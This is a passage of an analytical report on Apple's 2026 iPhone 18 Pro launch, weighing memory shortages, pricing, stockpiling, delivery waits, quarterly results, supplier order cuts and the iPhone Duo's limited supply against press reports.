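Whether a $100 price rise was enough depends on whether Apple wanted to protect its gross profit in dollars or its margin as a percentage. On the published estimates, 12 GB of memory cost $75 to $115 more in mid-2026 than in 2025. A $100 rise roughly covers that increase, leaving aside the higher cost of storage chips. To also keep a gross margin of 37.5%, Apple would have had to raise the price by $120 to $184. On the July call, an analyst asked Cook which of the two Apple was protecting. According to the transcript that Snell published, Cook said that Apple weighs units, revenue and margin together, over the long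 term, without a formula.

Apple accepted thinner margins. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a gross margin of 47.9% for the September quarter, including about one point from tariff refunds. Without the refunds, it would have been about 46.9%, down from 48.1% in the June quarter. Apple forecast 45% to 46% for the December quarter.

A higher price discourages some buyers, which shortens the queue, and brings in more money per gigabyte of memory, but it doesn't produce more phones. A company that expected to sell every phone it could build could have raised the price by more than $100. Apple's restraint might mean that it expected a fairly good supply of the iPhone 18 Pro. But a company thinking about its market share over several years would also have held back, so the price is weak evidence of how short memory was.

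### Building phones early

Apple could also build phones early, before memory prices rose further. Sellers (2026), in *Apple is beefing up inventor to weather memory price increases*, reported in June that Apple's US phone inventory had risen above its level in 2025, when the company rushed phones into the country ahead of new tariffs. The figures came from the research firm Counterpoint, which measures inventory in weeks of sales.

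Counterpoint's explanation was that phones built in the first half of 2026 contain memory bought at first-half prices. The figures are limited evidence because they cover only one country and because part of the increase was a recovery from unusually low stock, after the iPhone 17 sold faster than expected. Sellers also relayed Counterpoint's view that the stock would help Apple keep its prices steady for the rest of 2026, but Apple had raised them by September.

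These phones, mainly iPhone 17s, could not directly relieve a shortage of A20 Pros. They could help indirectly, because each iPhone 17 already in a warehouse in September was one that Apple didn't have to build in the autumn, when memory was scarce. The main risk of stockpiling phones is that a new model makes them harder to sell. That risk was small for the standard iPhone 17, which had no successor coming until spring, but greater for the iPhone 17 Pro, which Apple discontinued in September.

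Cook said in July that Apple had been "pulling supply ahead" and that "at some point there's a limit to that". A part that Apple takes in June is no longer available in September unless the supplier can make more, and Apple's suppliers had little spare capacity.

Apple also increased its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing services by $33 billion in the September quarter, according to Snell, who attributed the increase to memory. Part of the increase probably came from higher prices for the same quantities, and part from preparation for the holidays. Commitments made that late could help phones built in 2027 more than the first iPhone 18 Pros.

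### What could still help in August

By 5 August Apple had settled the design of the iPhone 18 Pro, and TSMC had started production. Putting less memory in the phone would have required new packages and another round of testing. The reports about the standard A20 give some idea of when Apple usually makes such decisions. The packaging rumor appeared about eleven months before the expected launch of the phone with that chip, and Kuo forecast 9 GB of memory about nine months before the launch.

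| Choice | When Apple had to act | Effect on the number of iPhone 18 Pros at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Change the memory size or packaging | most of a year before launch | none by August |
| Postpone the standard iPhone 18 | about a year before launch, judging by the 2025 report | may leave more memory for the Pro |
| Build older iPhones early | first half of 2026 | may free some memory in the autumn |
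| Order fewer processors | at least three months ahead | none, but leaves fewer processors waiting |
| Set a higher price | until the announcement on 9 September | none, but reduces demand |
| Move memory from other products | weeks ahead | some |
| Speed up deliveries | days or weeks ahead | some |

Only the last two choices could have put more phones in shops by 18 September. Culpan reported that Apple and its assemblers were trying to speed up deliveries. Doing so means persuading a memory maker to serve Apple first, or sending parts by air, and it works only if the memory exists.

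Comparing prices understates the difficulty of moving memory between products. Memory already packaged for other products wouldn't suit the A20 Pro, so Apple would have to ask its suppliers to redirect unpackaged dies of a suitable type.

Apple could also divert only so much memory from the Mac. Mac revenue was $10.4 billion in the June quarter. Assuming an average price of $1,300 and 16 GB per machine, that is 8 million Macs containing 128 million GB. That much memory would supply fewer than 11 million iPhone 18 Pros, and six weeks' worth would supply only about 5 million. If $1 billion of processors meant around 16 million chips, which is one of the more plausible estimates, Apple could not have found memory for all of them before launch even if it had stopped making Macs. A smaller transfer could still have kept phones in shops for another week or two.

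Apple could also decide where to send the phones it had. According to Apple, the iPhone 18 Pro went on sale in more than 65 countries and regions on 18 September and in 20 others a week later. This gave the factories more time to build stock for the second group. Apple had staggered earlier launches in the same way, so the gap isn't a sign of unusual trouble.

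## How the iPhone 18 Pro launch turned out

The launch went much as Culpan had forecast. Apple released the iPhone 18 Pro in September. The first people to order it received it on the first day of sales, and anyone who hesitated over the weekend had to wait two to four weeks. A DRAM shortage is one of several possible causes of those waits. By October, some suppliers said demand had been weaker than Apple planned.

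| August expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| The launch would not slip | Sales of the Pro models began on 18 September |
| Apple would meet initial demand | An hour after pre-orders opened, very few models showed a delay |
| Online waits would then lengthen | By 14 September, new US orders were due between 29 September and 13 October |
| Shops might run out | Apple's shops had few foldables left by early November; the reports on the Pro models covered online orders |

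The delayed launch that some outlets had added to Culpan's story didn't happen.

### Release dates

Apple announced the iPhone 18 Pro, the Pro Max and the foldable iPhone Duo on 9 September. Pre-orders for the two Pro models opened at 5 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday 12 September, according to MacRumors' *Didn't Pre-Order an iPhone 18 Pro Yet?* (2026), and sales began on Friday 18 September. That was the usual time of year, as the iPhone 17 had gone on sale on 19 September 2025.

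The Duo, which August reports had called the iPhone Ultra, went on sale on 23 October (Tronco, 2026, *A $100 price hike may be all it takes to scare off*), more than six weeks after Apple announced it. Apple has released a difficult new design late before, without a memory crisis. It announced the iPhone X in September 2017 and started selling it in November. The Duo's delay might therefore reflect the difficulty of the design rather than missing parts.

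### Delivery times in the first eight weeks

AppleInsider's *iPhone 18 Pro pre-orders off to a surprisingly slow start* (2026) reported hardly any delays after the first hour of pre-orders and suggested that the phone was selling out more slowly than usual. It gave four possible reasons: the economy, better supply than normal, buyers waiting for the Duo, and the unusual Saturday opening.

Two days later, the launch-day stock had sold out. The News International's *iPhone 18 Pro preorders now delays to October* (2026) lists the delivery windows shown on Apple's US store on 14 September, and the table converts them into waiting times.

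| Date of order | Model | Delivery | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September, at the opening | both | 18 September | 6 days |
| 14 September | iPhone 18 Pro | 29 September to 6 October | 15–22 days |
| 14 September | iPhone 18 Pro Max | 6 to 13 October | 22–29 days |
| 13 November | iPhone 18 Pro Max | – | about a week |

*iPhone 18 Pro, Pro Max pre-orders now delayed to October* (Christoffel, 2026) described the same delays for most models. Tom's Guide's *Bad news*, which also covered the phone carriers, reported that some dates later moved into November. *iPhone 18 Pro wait times stretch well into October* (Hardy, 2026) reported that new orders still faced waits into October a week after sales began, which analysts took as a sign of strong demand. The last row comes from *iPhone 18 Pro Max orders still face weeklong wait* (Hardy, 2026), published exactly eight weeks after sales began.

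The fairest comparison would be with the delivery windows Apple quoted for the iPhone 17 Pro two days into its pre-orders. AppleInsider's remark about a slower start than usual covers only the first hour. Apple's statements show that the iPhone 17 was also scarce in the weeks that followed. At the end of October 2025, Cook called demand for it "off the chart" and Apple said that supply was constrained, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2025 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2025). A memory crisis is therefore not needed to explain a shortage of new iPhones in the autumn.

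The difference in delivery times between the two Pro models is more informative. On 14 September the Pro Max took a week longer to arrive than the Pro, although both have the same processor and the same 12 GB of memory, so Apple can put a finished A20 Pro into either. A memory shortage could lengthen the wait for both phones, but it can't easily explain why one wait was longer. Either Apple underestimated how many people wanted the larger phone, or it was short of a part that only the larger phone uses, such as its screen or battery.

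The delivery window for the Pro Max was the same for every color and storage size. If Apple had been short of one casing color or one size of storage chip, some versions should have arrived sooner than others. This suggests a limit that all versions shared, which could be the processor package but could equally be the screen, the cameras or the assembly lines. However, Apple quotes delivery in blocks of about a week, so small differences between versions may not show.

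### What the waits can show about August

A delivery estimate depends on the number of unfilled orders and the rate at which Apple can fill them. If 6 million people are waiting and Apple ships 2 million phones a week, the last of them waits three weeks. The wait is the same if 12 million people are waiting and Apple ships 4 million a week. The online store would show the same date in both cases, although Apple may have a production problem in the first and has a very popular phone in the second.

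Even if production is the problem, the missing part may not be memory. A shortage of processors would also have caused long waits, and in July Cook blamed the shortages he expected that quarter mainly on advanced chip processes, as iClarified also reported.

Because Kuo also accepted that memory was short, the waits can't separate his version from Culpan's.

The long waits are only weak evidence that the stockpile existed, since new iPhones often sell out. Someone who in August thought the stockpile 50% likely, and put the chance of long waits at 70% if it existed and 60% if it didn't, should now think it about 54% likely. These percentages are only an illustration, but any reasonable estimates of the two chances of long waits will be close together.

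A smooth launch would have been equally poor evidence against Culpan's report. Suppose 16 million processors were waiting on 5 August, and from 12 August enough memory arrived for 6 million phones a week while TSMC kept making 4 million processors a week. The backlog would shrink by 2 million a week and last until early October.

Apple could have had a comfortable launch while millions of processors were still waiting in Taiwan for memory, so buyers might not have noticed the delay. If packaging takes two weeks, and assembly and shipping another two, memory had to reach TSMC by 21 August to be in a phone on the first day of sales. The deliveries from 12 to 21 August would have been enough for nearly 8 million phones, on top of any that Apple had already built.

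The iPhone 18 Pro was in good supply on the first day, but buyers soon faced waits. This matches Culpan's forecast but doesn't confirm his explanation. If phones had been plentiful from the start, with no waits in the following weeks, that would have been weak evidence against the stockpile's existence.

### Apple's results of 2 November

Apple's revenue for the September quarter rose 12% to $114.5 billion, and iPhone revenue rose 17.5%, according to Snell (2026) in *Apple announces record $114.5B fourth-quarter results*. iPhone revenue was $57.6 billion, a record for a September quarter, which 박 (2026), in *애플, 영업익 10% 늘었지만…"메모리값 전례 없는 수준*, attributes to strong early sales of the iPhone 18 Pro. In July, when it warned of worsening supply, Apple forecast iPhone growth in the mid-teens, according to iClarified, so the result was slightly better than the company expected.

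The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (no relation to Apple's finance chief) notes in *Apple’s Record Quarter as the Ternus Era Unfolds* (2026) that the quarter ended on 26 September and included only about eight days of iPhone 18 Pro sales. The comparison with the previous year is still mostly fair, because the iPhone 17 went on sale at the same point in the 2025 quarter. But Apple launched cheaper models alongside the Pro phones in 2025, while the only new phones it had on sale during those eight days in 2026 were the two expensive ones.

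Higher prices helped Apple's revenue grow, though probably less for the iPhone than for the rest of the business. Michael Parekh cites a Wall Street Journal article that credited price increases with much of Apple's growth. The June increases on Macs and iPads applied to the whole quarter, while iPhone prices rose only in September. An extra $100 on each of 10 million phones would add $1 billion, compared with the $8.6 billion increase in iPhone revenue.

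These results reflect the phones Apple had ready for launch more than the shortage afterward. Most of the phones customers ordered on 14 September were due in October, so their revenue belongs to the December quarter. Because the figures end on 26 September, a severe shortage in October would barely affect them.

On the earnings call, Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, blamed the shortages on "less flexibility in the supply chain", according to Snell. He expected memory to limit the supply of Macs and iPads through the holiday quarter but said processor supply was improving. TSMC was now making the A20 Pro and the M6, Apple's newest Mac processor, on its N2 process, which took some pressure off the older processes. *Apple Expects Memory Shortages to Limit Mac and iPad Holiday Supply* (Levytam, 2026) gives the same account.

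| Product | Supply, according to Apple on 2 November | Reason Apple gave |
|---|---|---|
| Mac | short through the holiday quarter | mainly memory |
| iPad | short through the holiday quarter | mainly memory |
| iPhone Duo | short, with no date for catching up | production still increasing; no part named |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | not among the products expected to be short over the holidays | – |

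In July, Cook had called processors the primary constraint and talked about memory mostly as a cost. By November, Apple was telling investors that a memory shortage would keep it from meeting demand for computers and tablets. Culpan's general account, that N2 production was going well and DRAM was causing the delay, looks more believable after that statement, although it came three months later and concerned other products.

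Delivery times for the Mac Studio support Apple's explanation. In early November, the version with the M5 Ultra processor took seven to eight weeks to arrive, or 10 to 12 weeks with 512 GB of memory, according to *The iPhone Duo isn’t the only Apple product facing availability constraints* (Sellers, 2026). The processor is the same in both, so the additional wait probably comes from the memory. The same comparison isn't possible for the iPhone 18 Pro, because every model has 12 GB.

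The iPad mini comes closest to the situation Culpan described. Ternus told investors that the new model, introduced in late October, uses the A20 Pro, according to 刘蕊's Chinese transcript of the call, *苹果财报会实录* (2026). Apple also expected its tablets to be short of memory while processors became easier to get, but Khan was speaking of iPads in general, and most of them use other processors.

Apple said less about the supply of the iPhone 18 Pro. In his opening remarks, Ternus said he was delighted with the response to both Pro models and praised their cameras, batteries and performance. He also said that iPhone revenue had grown despite supply constraints, but he was talking about all iPhones, which for most of the quarter meant the iPhone 17. Apple didn't say whether a lack of memory had held back the iPhone 18 Pro.

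For the December quarter, Apple forecast revenue growth of 7% to 10% and a gross margin of 45% to 46%. Memory was the main reason for the lower margin, but 박 reports that the forecast also includes the cost of running Apple's new AI version of Siri for more customers. The slower growth is harder to explain and could reflect too little memory, weaker demand, or the absence of a standard iPhone 18.

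### The reported cut in component orders

On 9 October the business newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that Apple had told some suppliers to make fewer parts for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. According to Tronco's account of the report, Apple's component orders for October were at least 15% below its original request. An unnamed executive at a supplier put the reduction at 15% to 20% for both phones. Apple hadn't confirmed the cuts and didn't immediately respond to Fortune's questions.

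Nikkei's sources blamed the cut on demand, which they said had been weaker than expected since late August, and suppliers pointed to the higher price. A supply-chain manager said demand was lower than in years when Apple launched all its models together, although suppliers didn't think the split launch was the only reason. Not every supplier would feel the cut in October, because some parts take longer to make than others.

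Late August is an odd starting date for weak demand, because nobody could order an iPhone 18 Pro until 12 September. The sources may have meant the phone market in general, which the research firm IDC had just forecast would shrink by 16.7% in 2026. Or they may have inferred weak demand because Apple was placing smaller orders with them.

That inference can be wrong during a memory shortage. If Apple has memory for only 85 of every 100 phones it planned, it doesn't need screens, cameras or casings for the other 15. A company that makes casings would see its orders fall by 15% and might reasonably conclude that the phone wasn't selling. Kuo had said in August that Apple was cutting its shipment plans because it couldn't get enough memory, so the October cut could have resulted from the same decision.

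Padding could also explain the cut. A company that fears a shortage often requests more parts than it needs and trims the order later. A cut from an inflated request would be weak evidence about either demand or memory supply.

Still, weak demand is probably the better explanation for most of the cut. The people closest to the orders gave that reason, and it fits the slow first hour of pre-orders. In November, *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease* (Liu, 2026) similarly cited supply-chain sources who said Apple was less confident about sales volumes for its 2026 products than its earnings presentation suggested. Apple had attributed nearly all the pressure on its hardware to supply, an explanation any company would rather give investors than weak demand.

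The price alone is a less convincing cause. Apple knew about the $100 increase before anyone else, and a cut from its original plan reflects how far demand fell short of its expectations. The price therefore helps explain the cut only if buyers reacted more strongly than Apple expected, which they may well have done after a year of expensive phones and computers.

Apple cut orders for phones that customers were waiting weeks to receive, but it could have had too few phones in September and still expected to have too many by Christmas. The September waits reflected how many phones Apple had built compared with the first rush of orders. Parts it ordered for October would go into phones it sold mostly in November and December, after that rush.

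The Pro Max was still not available immediately on 13 November, when Hardy wrote that demand exceeded supply. But the one-week wait was short compared with September's, and part of it was ordinary delivery time. Either weak demand or recovering supply could explain the shorter wait.

A large fall in Pro production should also have left more memory for the Mac. But on 2 November Khan still expected Macs to be in short supply through the holidays. Either the cut was too small to free much memory, or the memory couldn't be switched to Macs that quickly.

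### The iPhone Duo shortage

The foldable iPhone Duo was much harder to get than the Pro models. A Duo ordered on 3 November was expected to arrive in late January 2027, about 12 weeks later, according to Chawake's *Apple can’t say when iPhone Duo supply constraints will ease* (2026). *苹果CEO特努斯承认iPhone Duo供应受限* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that Apple's shops had few left to reserve online.

Ternus told Reuters that the "Duo is constrained as of today" and that "the ramp" (the gradual increase in a new product's output) "is going well" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *There’s no timeline for when Apple will catch up to demand*). Khan used almost the same words on the earnings call (Mehrotra, 2026, *Apple admits iPhone Duo is in limited supply*). Neither man would predict when supply would meet demand, and neither blamed memory in these remarks.

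Memory is unlikely to be the main cause of the Duo's long wait. The Duo probably brings Apple far more revenue per gigabyte of memory than the Pro models do, so if Apple had been rationing memory, the Duo should have been the last iPhone to run short. Instead, it had by far the longest wait. The folding screen and hinge are more likely to have limited supply, since Apple had never needed them in large numbers before.

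Some Duos also had a problem with the inner display. Apple acknowledged it in late October and told affected owners to ask for a replacement. Ternus said customers had returned only a very small proportion of the phones for this reason. Replacements use up phones that Apple could otherwise sell, but at that rate they can't explain a 12-week wait.

One of Nikkei's sources had expected order cuts for the Duo, like those for the Pro models, once it was on sale. Ten days after the release, Apple couldn't make enough Duos to meet demand. The prediction may still prove right, since the first buyers of an unusual phone are not a good guide to later sales, but the early shortage is a reason for some caution about the suppliers' view of demand.

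In early December the holiday quarter still had several weeks to run, and Apple normally reports its results at the end of January. Those results will be the first to cover a full quarter of iPhone 18 Pro sales, including the October deliveries not included in the September figures. Duos ordered at the start of November were also due at about the end of January.
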